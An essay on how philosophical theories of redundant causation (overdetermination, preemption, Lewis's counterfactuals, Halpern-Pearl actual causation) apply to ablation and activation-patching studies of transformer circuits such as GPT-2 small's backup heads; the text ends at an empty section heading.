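# Overdetermination, preemption and the causes of a neural network's output

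## What redundant causes are and where they appear in a language model

An effect has redundant causes when several things are present that could have brought it about, and it would still have happened without any one of them. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly using examples of assassins, poisoners and thrown rocks, because they contradict the most natural account of what a cause is. Redundant causes also appear in language models, the neural networks that continue a text one word or word-piece at a time. Researchers sometimes switch off the part of a network that seemed to produce a word, and the network produces the word anyway, either because another part takes over or because many parts were already contributing to it. Researchers who want to say which part caused the word then face the same problem as the philosophers, but they can inspect every part of the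 network and rerun it with one part changed.

### Two rocks and a bottle

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, and Mueller (2024) applied it to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. In one version, the rocks arrive together, each with enough force to shatter the bottle alone. In the other, Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be.

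The obvious test for a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. Dyrkolbotn (2017) states this "but-for" test formally in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*: X is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome occurred and some other value of X would have prevented it. When Suzy's and Billy's rocks arrive together, neither throw passes the test, because the other rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Yet the bottle would have survived if neither child had thrown. Neither throw passes in the staggered version either, because without Suzy's throw Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, and without Billy's throw nothing would have changed.

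So the test gives the same pair of results for two quite different stories. In the staggered story, hardly anyone doubts that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, so the test is plainly wrong about Suzy. With the simultaneous rocks, the right answer is in dispute, though nobody thinks the bottle broke by itself. David Lewis, who built the best-known theory of causation on the but-for idea, thought such cases make poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* (2003) that each throw is a cause in its own right. The test errs only by missing causes. As Dyrkolbotn remarks, it is hard to see how it could be wrong when it does identify one.

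Schaffer takes his definitions from Lewis. Redundant causation occurs when several distinct events happen, each of which would have caused the effect without the others. The case is symmetric overdetermination if the events are on a par, like the simultaneous rocks, and preemption if only one causes the effect and the other is a backup that gets cut off. Dyrkolbotn uses "overdetermining" differently, for anything that a theory counts as a cause and that fails the but-for test, which would include Suzy's throw in the staggered story.

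Another example of preemption helps with networks because its backup never acts. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first pulls her trigger, and the second sees this and holds his fire. Unlike Billy, who threw his rock, the second assassin never shoots, so the event that makes him a redundant factor is his taking aim.

These questions are all about actual causes, meaning whatever caused a particular effect on a particular occasion. "Smoking caused Bill's cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, while "smoking causes cancer" is a claim about a general tendency. For a language model, the occasion is one run on one prompt. The distinction is easy to lose because researchers usually report an average over hundreds or thousands of prompts, which describes a tendency.

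Philosophers of mind debate a related question, raised by Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, about whether a mental state can cause behaviour when a physical state is already sufficient for it. Those two states belong to different levels of description of one person, whereas the redundant causes discussed here are separate parts at the same level, and an experimenter can remove one while leaving the other in place.

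Redundant causes don't require an unlikely coincidence, such as two rocks striking a window at the same instant. Schaffer gives the example of a single large rock that breaks a window. Its eastern half would have been enough to break the window, and so would its western half, and they arrive together because they are joined. Similarly, the parts of a network all come out of the same training on the same data. Mueller points out that engineers can prune a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance, which suggests that much of the network is dispensable.

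### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers. Many of the examples come from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each (144 in all). The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every later component reads it and adds its own output to it. In the notation of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an attention layer turns the stream *x* into *x + y*, where *y* is the sum of the outputs of the layer's heads.

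An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, reads mostly from those with the most weight ("attends to" them), and adds a transformed copy of what it read to the stream at the current position. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

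The final residual stream is a sum, so researchers can ask how much each component added to a given token's logit and treat the amounts as votes. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream carries information around every component by construction. If researchers remove one head, later layers still receive everything else, but their own output may change because that head's contribution is missing. Only heads in later layers can take over from the removed head, because those in the same layer or earlier ones never received its output.

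Researchers take a head away, which they call ablation, by replacing its output with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual output as a kind of baseline. They instead used an average taken over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This average removes the information about which name the head was passing on but keeps the fact that it was passing on a name. Researchers therefore have to choose what counts as a head's absence, whereas the absence of a rock is fairly clear.

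### The indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small continues an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

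Their explanation is a circuit of 26 heads, a set of components that they propose as responsible for the behaviour. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), which work at the last position of the prompt, read from the second "John" and write a signal into the stream that makes the three name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two further heads make the right name less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

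Wang and colleagues hypothesise that backup heads do not normally move the name to the output and do so only when the name movers are missing. The researchers discovered these heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers together, expecting the behaviour to collapse, and lost only 5 per cent of the logit difference. They then looked for the heads with the largest direct influence on the output in this damaged model and labelled the top eight as backups. Because they identified the heads this way, the label does not establish that the heads are inactive when the model is undamaged.

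If the label is right, the name movers correspond to the first assassin and the backups to the second, and Mueller describes backup heads as a case of preemption. But in his view, nobody had yet demonstrated symmetric overdetermination in a large language model when he wrote in 2024. The effects of components that push toward the same word usually add up, and each makes a measurable difference to the total. He explains that a true case could arise if two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, and either one alone drives it close to its ceiling. Removing one of the two then changes almost nothing.

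Whether contributions that add up can be redundant depends on what one takes the effect to be. Every contribution makes some difference to the exact logit of "Mary", but many may be dispensable if the effect is only that "Mary" gets the highest logit. Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that overdetermination never happens, because each rock that hits a window alters exactly how it shatters. Schaffer replies that by this standard a hound baying in the distance helps to cause a murder, since its sound makes some tiny difference to how the murder happens. That seems right for ordinary causal talk, but people do care about a logit to one or two decimal places, so the fine-grained description is harder to dismiss for a network than for a window. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a yes-or-no measure, such as whether the right token ranked first,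 may hide a large contributor that doesn't change the result. It may also make one contributor look solely responsible because it happened to be the one that pushed the total past the threshold.

### OR and BACKUP

Two toy models, small enough to work out by hand, show the difference between the two rock stories. Each model is a set of structural equations, meaning a list of variables and a rule that sets each variable's value from the variables it directly depends on. A value of 1 means active and 0 means inactive.

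- **OR:** A = 1, B = 1, and Y = A or B.
- **BACKUP:** A = 1, R = 1, B = R and not A, and Y = A or B. Since A is active, B is actually 0.

An OR gate corresponds to the example of two rocks that hit at the same time. Wang and colleagues use two identical circuits, running in parallel and joined by an OR, to show how an incomplete explanation can look complete. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, even though the model uses both. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe that a preference for small explanations makes this problem worse, because dropping the second circuit then counts as an improvement.

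BACKUP represents the pair of assassins. R is the backup's readiness, such as the second assassin taking aim, or the information in the residual stream that a backup head would need to copy "Mary". B is the backup's output.

Removing A by setting it to 0 leaves Y at 1 in both models, so A is not a but-for cause of Y in either. In OR, Y stays at 1 because B is still 1. In BACKUP, Y stays at 1 because B becomes "1 and not 0", which is 1. The only difference is that removing A switches B on in BACKUP but not in OR, which can't be seen from the output alone. Removing only R from BACKUP changes neither B nor Y. Removing both A and R brings Y down to 0, as does removing both A and B in OR.

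The match is exact because substituting the rule for B into the rule for Y in BACKUP gives Y = A or (R and not A), which simplifies to Y = A or R. BACKUP is therefore the same function from A and R to Y as OR, so any difference between preemption and overdetermination here has to lie in the intermediate variable B. The redundant events in BACKUP are A and R. B's firing is not one of them, because Schaffer's definition covers only events that actually happened, and B did not fire.

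Mueller writes that simple ablation would discover the preempting component in such cases and miss only the backup. In BACKUP it misses both, because the backup takes over completely. Mueller's claim holds when the backup takes over only partially, as often seems to happen in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that compensation restores about 70 per cent of the lost effect, which leaves 30 per cent for an ablation to detect. More generally, a component's causal importance depends on which other components remain available, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes for language models.

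### Noising and denoising

Researchers often take their substitute values from a second run of the model instead of using zeros or averages. This run uses a prompt altered to break the behaviour, for instance one with three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes such an experiment as three runs, one on each prompt and a third with a value swapped in. In noising, the third run uses the original prompt, with one component set to its value from the altered prompt. If the behaviour breaks, that component was necessary to maintain it. In denoising, the third run uses the altered prompt, with one component restored to its value from the original prompt. If the behaviour returns, that component was sufficient to restore it.

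Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising and denoising can give different results for the same components. If the output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the output, but denoising just one restores nothing because the other is still off. If either one is enough, noising just one does nothing, while denoising just one restores the output in full. Chen and colleagues show more generally that both procedures recover complete sums, but only noising recovers complete "and" structures and only denoising recovers complete "or" structures. Noising, which according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues is the current default for measuring a component's importance, therefore misses redundancy.

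For both procedures, the altered prompt switches off A and B in the toy model OR, and A and R in BACKUP, so Y is 0 in both models. R has to be off because the backup would otherwise keep Y at 1, and there would be no broken behaviour to restore. The score is the change in Y.

| Model | Component | Value on original prompt | Value on altered prompt | Noising score | Denoising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
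| OR | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BACKUP | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BACKUP | R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BACKUP | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising one component at a time finds no effect anywhere. Denoising does better, but in BACKUP it finds only A. Restoring A turns Y on. Restoring B does nothing, because A was active on the original prompt and held B at 0, so the experimenter copies a 0 into a place that already holds a 0. Denoising therefore misses a backup that was dormant on the original prompt.

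R had the value 1 on the original prompt. When that value is copied into the altered run, where A is off, B's rule gives 1, so Y comes on. R therefore scores as high as A, although it had no effect on Y on the original prompt. A researcher who measured only A and R would get the same scores as for A and B in OR, and could easily conclude that A and R played equal roles.

Backup heads are often described as "or" gates. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of them this way, and Chen and colleagues report that the "or" gates they find in language models typically link several backup paths for the same function. This description is adequate for predicting the effects of ablation, but it leaves open whether the paths are all active together or one suppresses the others, since both arrangements look like an "or" gate under ablation. Chen and colleagues sort connections into "and", "or" and sums,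 with no separate gate for "not", but BACKUP is a case of preemption because of its "not".

Denoising can still help test whether a head is idle, if the experimenter applies it to the head's own output (the B of the model) and not to the head's inputs. A head that was dormant on the original prompt should score about zero. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small, and several of the heads labelled as backups scored well above zero.

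## The view that a cause is what the output depends on

Most causal experiments on language models remove one component at a time, a method that finds no cause in either OR or BACKUP. These experiments rest on a theory that David Lewis set out half a century ago, which explains causation by what would have happened otherwise. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) connects this theory to the indirect effect, the standard measure of a component's importance. The indirect effect is the model's score on an ordinary run minus its score when an experimenter gives the component some other value. Lewis knew about backups from the start, and much of his work on causation is an attempt to deal with them.

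### Dependence and chains

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) defines dependence between two events that both happened. Event *e* depends on event *c* if *e* would not have happened without *c*. To decide what would have happened, we imagine the smallest change to the actual course of events that removes *c*. This usually means keeping the past as it was until just before *c*. Lewis holds that dependence is enough for causation.

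The main attraction of this idea is that it separates causes from things that merely accompany the effect. A working barometer's reading rises and falls with the air pressure, so either can be used to estimate the other. The reading depends on the pressure, because it would have been higher if the pressure had been higher. But the pressure does not depend on the reading. If the reading had been higher, the barometer would most likely have been faulty and the pressure the same.

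Lewis was arguing against regularity theories, which say roughly that a cause is any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that together guarantee the effect. He objected that a preempted backup can belong to such a set. R in BACKUP is an example, because R = 1 guarantees Y = 1 under the model's rules, whatever the value of A.

The barometer problem also arises in networks. Two heads might both carry information about "Mary" whenever "Mary" is the right answer, while only one of them affects the output. Researchers can find out which one by switching off each head in turn, but not by only recording activations. Mueller and colleagues similarly complain that researchers who used probing classifiers, small models trained to read a property off another model's activations, often did not check with an intervention whether the larger model used that property.

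A traditional complaint about Lewis's approach is that nobody can observe what would have happened. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down after a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. To find out what each one contributed, we would have to go back in time and change one of them. With a language model we can effectively do this, by running the same input again with one thing changed. The rerun also follows Lewis's rule about the past, because everything before the altered head stays as it was and we don't have to ask what earlier difference would have made the head inactive.

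Lewis thinks causation does not require dependence, since an effect may not depend on a cause that has a backup. He therefore counts *c* as a cause of *e* whenever they are linked by a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. This extension is already in his 1973 paper, although Mueller dates it to 1986.

### A repair for BACKUP

For A to cause Y in BACKUP, some event between them must depend on A, and Y must depend on that event. The only variable between them is B, which depends on A because A holds it at 0. But Y does not depend on B being 0, because Y would also be 1 if B were active. There is no chain of dependence from A to Y, so A is not a cause of Y.

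If A has only one output, D, treating D as a separate event does not help. In this case D = A, B = R and not D, and Y = D or B. D depends on A, but removing D turns on the backup, B, which keeps Y at 1, so the chain of dependence breaks between D and Y.

The chain returns if A's output comes in two copies. The backup reads one copy, C, and the other copy, D, goes straight to the final layer:

- **SPLIT:** A = 1, R = 1, C = A, D = A, B = R and not C, and Y = D or B.

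| Change to SPLIT | C | D | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove only C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove only D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing D alone reduces Y to 0, because C still suppresses the backup. D depends on A, so a chain runs from A through D to Y, and A is a cause. R does not start a chain, because removing it changes nothing else in the model. This matches the ordinary verdict about the two assassins.

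Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) discuss the same problem using diagrams of neurons that stimulate or inhibit one another. The intermediate event must come after the backup can no longer succeed, but before the point where the main and backup routes would join. Lewis considers a version with nothing between those two points, and so no chain of dependence, but dismisses it as too far-fetched to test a theory. BACKUP also has nothing between them, however, and a component with a single output is not far-fetched.

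A transformer usually has something in the gap. A head's contribution stays in the residual stream after the backup head has read it, so an experimenter can subtract it after the backup's layer, when the backup can no longer respond. If the logit of "Mary" then falls, it depends on the contribution at that later point, which depends on the head. The contribution at the earlier point and the contribution at the later point seem to count as two events, even if they are one vector in one stream, because the experimenter can change the later one without changing the earlier one.

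I still find it hard to believe that A is a cause in SPLIT and not in BACKUP.

Both models compute the same function from A and R to Y, and A plays the same role in each. They differ only in whether the backup and the final layer read from the same output or from separate ones.

### No repair for OR

In OR, nothing suppresses B, so there is no copy of A's output that we could remove while B is inactive. We can split A's output into any number of copies and add any number of steps before its route joins B's, but removing any of them leaves B at 1, and therefore Y at 1. Y depends only on what happens after the two routes join, where removing A alone makes no difference.

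In the *Postscripts*, Lewis borrows a possible solution from Martin Bunzl, who looked for an intermediate event that both causes produce together. Let M = A + B, so that M is 2, and let Y be 1 whenever M is at least 1. M would not have been 2 if either A or B had been absent. If Y depends on M's being 2, then A and B are each a cause of Y by way of M.

But removing A lowers M only to 1, which is still enough for Y, and Y changes only if M falls to 0. The chain from A to Y therefore works only if its two steps compare M = 2 with different alternatives. Lewis accepts this for his neurons, because he assumes that if a neuron's vigorous firing had not occurred, the neuron would not have fired at all, rather than firing weakly. In a network, the experimenter has to choose the alternative value of M, and will find that Y depends on M only if that value is 0 rather than 1.

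### Whether, when and how

Chains of dependence also fail for Suzy and Billy's staggered throws. Billy's rock is on course until the bottle breaks, so the shattering doesn't depend on any event along the path of Suzy's rock. Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2000) therefore changes what counts as dependence. *C* influences *E* if a substantial range of changes to whether, when or how *C* happens would change whether, when or how *E* happens. The bottle would have shattered differently if Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at its neck. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

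Lewis also uses an example in which nothing interrupts the backup. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer if orders conflict, advance. They would also have advanced if only one officer had shouted. The major's order is the cause, because the soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

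In a single run of a transformer, the output always comes after the last layer, so "when" has no obvious counterpart. "Whether" could mean whether "Mary" gets the highest logit, and "how" could mean the exact value of that logit. In the toy models, each variable has only two values, so influence amounts to the but-for test, which A still fails in BACKUP.

The result changes if the components can carry different names. Suppose A and R both carry "Mary", and Y takes A's name if A is active and R's name otherwise. Removing either one leaves the output at "Mary". Changing A's name to "Tom" changes the output to "Tom", whereas changing R's name has no effect. Influence therefore identifies A as the cause without any splitting of its output, provided that the backup stays off whenever A carries a name. An experimenter could find A by changing its name, but not by deleting it.

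The drawback is that far too many things have some influence. Poison works more slowly on a full stomach, so the victim's dinner affects when and how he dies. Lewis answers that influence comes in degrees and that we can neglect very small amounts. He would also count Billy's throw as a joint cause if it made about as much difference as Suzy's. Treating influence as a matter of degree suits a network, where many components shift the logit of "Mary" slightly, but it only ranks the components, and the researcher still has to choose a cutoff.

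Lewis still needs chains of influence, because a sufficiently thorough backup can remove direct influence. In an example from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist will take over Jones's brain if she predicts that he won't do what she wants. She predicts that he will, and does nothing. Any change to Jones's initial brain state would have led to the same behaviour, so that state doesn't directly influence his behaviour. But it does influence a later stage, made up of his brain state at that point and her decision not to intervene, and this stage influences what he does.

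### The boulder and the hiker

A well-known problem with chains is that they can link an event to an outcome it does not seem to have caused. Mueller takes an example from Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation* (2001), which credits it to Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger.

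This example has the same structure as SPLIT. The hiker ducks if there is a boulder, and survives if the hiker ducks or there is no boulder. In SPLIT, with R at its actual value of 1, D is active if A is, and Y is active if D is active or A is not. The boulder corresponds to A, ducking to D, and survival to Y. So the chain that makes A a cause of Y also makes the boulder a cause of survival. Anyone who accepts that A is a cause of Y but denies that the boulder is a cause of survival has to appeal to something these equations leave out.

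Lewis accepts both. He discusses cases in which Black makes a move, Red counters it and Red wins, and he concludes that Black's move caused Red's victory. He suspects that people resist this conclusion partly because they are thinking of how such moves generally help Black, rather than what this one did. He adds that historians routinely trace causes through chains in this way. Mueller prefers the view that causation is transitive only under certain conditions. Lewis and Mueller agree that dependence itself is not transitive.

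So two strong connections in a circuit do not establish that the first component affects the output. Mueller cites a condition from Joseph Halpern under which dependence does carry through the chain. The first component must be able to put the intermediate one into each of its possible states, and every path from the first component to the output must pass through the intermediate one. The ducking example fails the second requirement because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. Single heads and neurons will usually fail it too, since information can go around them. The whole residual stream after a layer may meet it, but is too large a unit to explain much.

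Mueller shows that researchers can miss parts of a model's computation if they keep only components that affect the output. He examined Pythia 70M, a small language model, on numbered lists where the next number is 4. An earlier circuit for this task contained a unit in layer 3 that promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit explained what activated it. Mueller looked for the causes of that unit's activation instead of the causes of the model's output. He found separate units that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers, and increasing sequences. He also found units that respond to numbers inside citations, which may have more to do with the texts he used than with counting.

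### Mueller's case for keeping dependence

Mueller concludes that theories like Lewis's are enough for studying networks if researchers interpret the results correctly. He rejects regularity theories because he says they end up equating causation with correlation, and so would add false causes. He grants that recent inferential theories, which define causes through rules that lead from cause to effect, deal explicitly with overdetermination. But he objects that researchers would struggle to get evidence that separates such causes from strong correlations. This objection seems weak for a network, because researchers could test those rules with interventions too.

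He finds a third approach more appealing, which treats causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity, such as energy in physics. However, he does not know what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer. He also points out that philosophers often turned to other theories because counterfactuals are hard to get outside a laboratory, which is not a problem with networks.

Mueller's claim that simple ablation finds a preempting component fails when the backup is complete, as in BACKUP. This follows from his own description, in which the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. An experimenter who measured B as well as Y would see the backup activate, which is a good reason to follow his advice about measuring effects inside the network.

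Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. Forcing B to 1 when A and R are off turns Y on, so this test would find the backup. But it shows only that B can produce the output, and B did nothing on the original prompt.

In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) respond to Mueller by looking for whole paths through GPT-2 small instead of judging each connection separately. This addresses the worry about transitivity more directly than the worry about redundancy. Their method begins by removing connections one at a time, as long as the model's top prediction stays the same. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness*, Chen and colleagues show that this kind of search discards whichever input to an OR gate it tests first and keeps the other.

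Mueller argues that these problems arise in networks as well as in yes-or-no examples, even though networks are continuous and allow partial effects. One component can strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. Researchers also tend to turn their continuous measurements into yes-or-no answers when they apply a cutoff to decide what belongs in a circuit.

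A continuous measure can also miss a redundant cause. In Mueller's case of a neuron whose response levels off, the activation might be 0.018 with no input, 0.982 with either of two inputs, and 0.99999 with both. When both are present, removing one lowers the activation by about 0.018, while removing both lowers it by about 0.98. The objection is much stronger when contributions add up. Mueller also rejects the reply that missing a few causes is harmless, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then keep missing the same kinds.

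### Evidence since 2024

Mueller remarked that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers have since found more redundancy, but the results below do not settle whether such overdetermination occurs in these models. *Representation in large language models* calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, though it relies on earlier research and does not distinguish overdetermination from redundancy. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues report in language models are closer to what Mueller had in mind, but some of them may be backups.

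*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with units built to perform logical operations. Ablating a single unit that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of prediction error. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output, and so from every unit that carried the feature, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. Many small additive contributions could produce this contrast. The paper also reports that removing a block of units did more damage than removing the units separately would predict. This is better evidence of redundancy, though it does not establish that any one unit would have been enough alone.

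*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) follows circuits as they develop during training. Shortly after a circuit formed, ablating single heads recovered its known parts in 10 of 11 combinations of task and model size. By the end of training, no single head met the test on a copying task in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to the circuits having spread into redundant copies. If all the copies are active together and each is sufficient, this would be the case Mueller was looking for. But a head with a complete backup would also fail the test, so researchers would need to check whether the other copies were already active before the ablation.

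## The view that dependence should be tested with other parts held fixed

Ablating A in BACKUP leaves Y at 1 because B switches on. But the experimenter can also overwrite B, holding it at 0, its value on the ordinary run, while removing A. Y then drops to 0. A witness is a variable that the experimenter holds at its ordinary value in this way so that it cannot compensate.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl based an influential definition of actual causation on this kind of test. The hard part is deciding which variables we may hold fixed, and at what values. If we could hold any variable at any value, we could hold A at 0. Y would then depend on R, so the second assassin's taking aim would count as a cause of the dictator's death, although he never fired. Most of the definition consists of restrictions that prevent this.

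### The 2005 definition

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, set out the definition that people usually date to the article's journal publication in 2005. It applies to a given set of structural equations in given circumstances. X = x is an actual cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X actually has the value x, and the effect actually occurs.
- **AC2:** We can divide the variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find another value x′ for X and values w′ for W, such that:
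  - (a) the effect does not occur when X is x′ and the variables in W have the values w′;
  - (b) the effect still occurs when X stays at x, even if we set any of the variables in W to their values in w′ and hold any of those in Z at their actual values.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

X can be one variable or several. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions from X. Without it, if lighting a match caused a fire, lighting a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

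Part (a) of AC2 is the but-for test, carried out in circumstances that may differ from the actual ones, and part (b) limits how much they may differ. The words "any of the variables in W" were added because of a counterexample to an earlier version. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man doesn't shoot. A third man loads his own gun and kills the prisoner. The earlier version counted the first man's loading as a cause of death, because the prisoner's life would have depended on it if the second man had shot and the third had not. The 2005 version requires us to also consider changing only one of those two facts. If we change only the third man's action, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives even though the first man loaded the gun, so the loading fails part (b). A head that sends information to a component that stayed inactive is in the same position as the first man.

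In BACKUP, A passes the test with B held at 0. Y is 0 when A and B are both 0, which satisfies part (a), and Y is 1 whenever A is 1, which satisfies part (b).

R can affect Y only when A is 0, so A has to be in W with the value 0. Removing R then brings Y to 0, so R passes part (a). For part (b), we put R back to 1, leave A at 0 and hold B at its actual value of 0. Because B was inactive on the actual run, Y is still 0 and R fails.

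In OR, A passes the test with B set to 0, because Y then has the same value as A, and B passes with A set to 0 for the same reason. Halpern and Pearl accept that when two arsonists each drop a match, and either match would have been enough to burn the forest, each match is a cause. Their 2005 definition also counts each match as a cause when the fire needs both.

### Halpern's 2015 modification

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) allows witnesses to be held only at their actual values. AC1 and AC3 stay the same. AC2 now requires only that the effect would not occur if X had some other value x′ and the variables in some set W kept their actual values. Part (b) becomes unnecessary, since setting variables to values they already have changes nothing.

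This makes no difference to BACKUP. B was actually 0, so we can still hold it at 0 while we remove A, and A is a cause. R is not a cause, because A remains at 1 whichever variables we hold fixed.

The result is different for OR. B was actually 1, so we can no longer set it to 0 to reveal the effect of A, and neither A nor B passes the test alone. Setting both to 0 changes Y to 0, so the pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause. He suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one in this sense.

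| Model | Candidate | But-for test | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | A | Fails | Cause | Cause |
| BACKUP | R | Fails | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| OR | A | Fails | Cause | Part of a cause |
| OR | B | Fails | Cause | Part of a cause |
| OR | A and B together | Passes | Not a cause (fails AC3) | Cause |

Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the 2005 one, but the reverse does not hold. In one of his examples, a lamp is controlled by three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1, and it comes on if at least two of them are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. The 2005 definition makes the first switch a cause, because the lamp would have depended on it if the second switch had been at 1. The 2015 definition does not, because the second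 switch was not actually at 1.

Both definitions also remove an oddity in Lewis's theory, which counts A as a cause in SPLIT but not in BACKUP. When B is held at 0, the model's output depends on A in both cases, whether or not A's output comes in two copies.

### The choice of variables

R is excluded from the causes in BACKUP only if the model includes B. Without B, the model reduces to OR, and R becomes a cause or part of one. Halpern makes the same point about the rocks. Suzy's and Billy's throws play the same role in a model that contains only the throws and the bottle, so he adds a variable for whether each rock hits.

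He also shows that extra variables can turn one kind of case into the other. Suppose lightning and a dropped match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. With three variables, for lightning, the match and the fire, this is OR. If we add a variable for "match without lightning" and say that the forest burns if there is lightning or if this new variable is 1, we get the equations of BACKUP, with lightning as A and the match as R. Lightning is then the only cause, and the match is not even part of a cause. If we instead add three variables, for lightning alone, the match alone and both together, then lightning and the match each become full causes under the 2015 definition, because removing either the lightning or the match while holding the two "alone" variables at 0 prevents the fire.

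Nothing about the forest has changed. Halpern considers this dependence on the choice of variables a merit, because the choice reflects what we care about. Halpern and Pearl likewise argue that a dispute about causes should often be a dispute about which model better represents the situation.

This dependence on the choice of variables is harder to accept for a network, where researchers want to discover whether a backup is idle. The network does restrict the choice, because a variable like B belongs in the model only if some component actually behaves that way. Researchers can check this by removing A and recording what the component does. They can't run such a check on "match without lightning", which only describes two other facts. Researchers still have to decide whether their variables are heads, neurons or groups of either, and a model built from those units won't show a preemption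 that happens inside a single unit.

### The needless antidote

A second problem remains even when everyone agrees on the variables. An assassin plans to poison someone's coffee but changes his mind. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim survives. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and here both conditions hold. The case has the same equations as OR, with the antidote as A and the absence of poison as B.

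The 2005 definition therefore makes the antidote a cause of survival, since the victim would have needed it if there had been poison. Halpern, who credits the example to Christopher Hitchcock, says most people would disagree. But many people think that each of two simultaneous rocks helps to break a bottle, and a definition that uses only the equations has to treat the antidote and the rock in the same way. The 2015 definition makes the antidote only part of a cause, which sounds less bad, but it also makes each rock only part of a cause.

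Hall (2007), in *Structural equations and causation*, argues that such models omit the difference between a thing's default state and a deviation from it. For example, coffee without poison is in its default state, while a rock flying towards a bottle is a deviation. Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, answers this criticism and offers counterexamples to Hall's alternative theory. McDonald (2025), in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, calls the underlying difficulty the problem of structural isomorphs, which are cases with the same equations but seemingly different causes.

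Preemption has the same problem. In another of Hitchcock's examples, the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. Perhaps the assassin wants to make the bodyguard look good. If A is the antidote and B is the absence of poison, then B is "not A" and survival is "A or B", which is BACKUP with R at 1.

Both definitions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because we can keep the poison in the coffee while removing the antidote. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable, since the antidote only counteracted a danger it had itself brought about. Yet the same test makes the first assassin a cause of the dictator's death. If we reject the test for the antidote, we need a reason to keep it for the assassin.

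The boulder from the previous section is a similar case. In a model with only the boulder, the ducking and the survival, the boulder is not a cause of survival, because without it the hiker survives whatever we hold fixed. If we add a variable for the boulder passing over the spot where the hiker stands, we can remove the original boulder while holding the new variable at its actual value. The hiker then doesn't duck, a boulder arrives anyway, and he dies, so in this model the boulder is a cause of his survival.

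### Normal values

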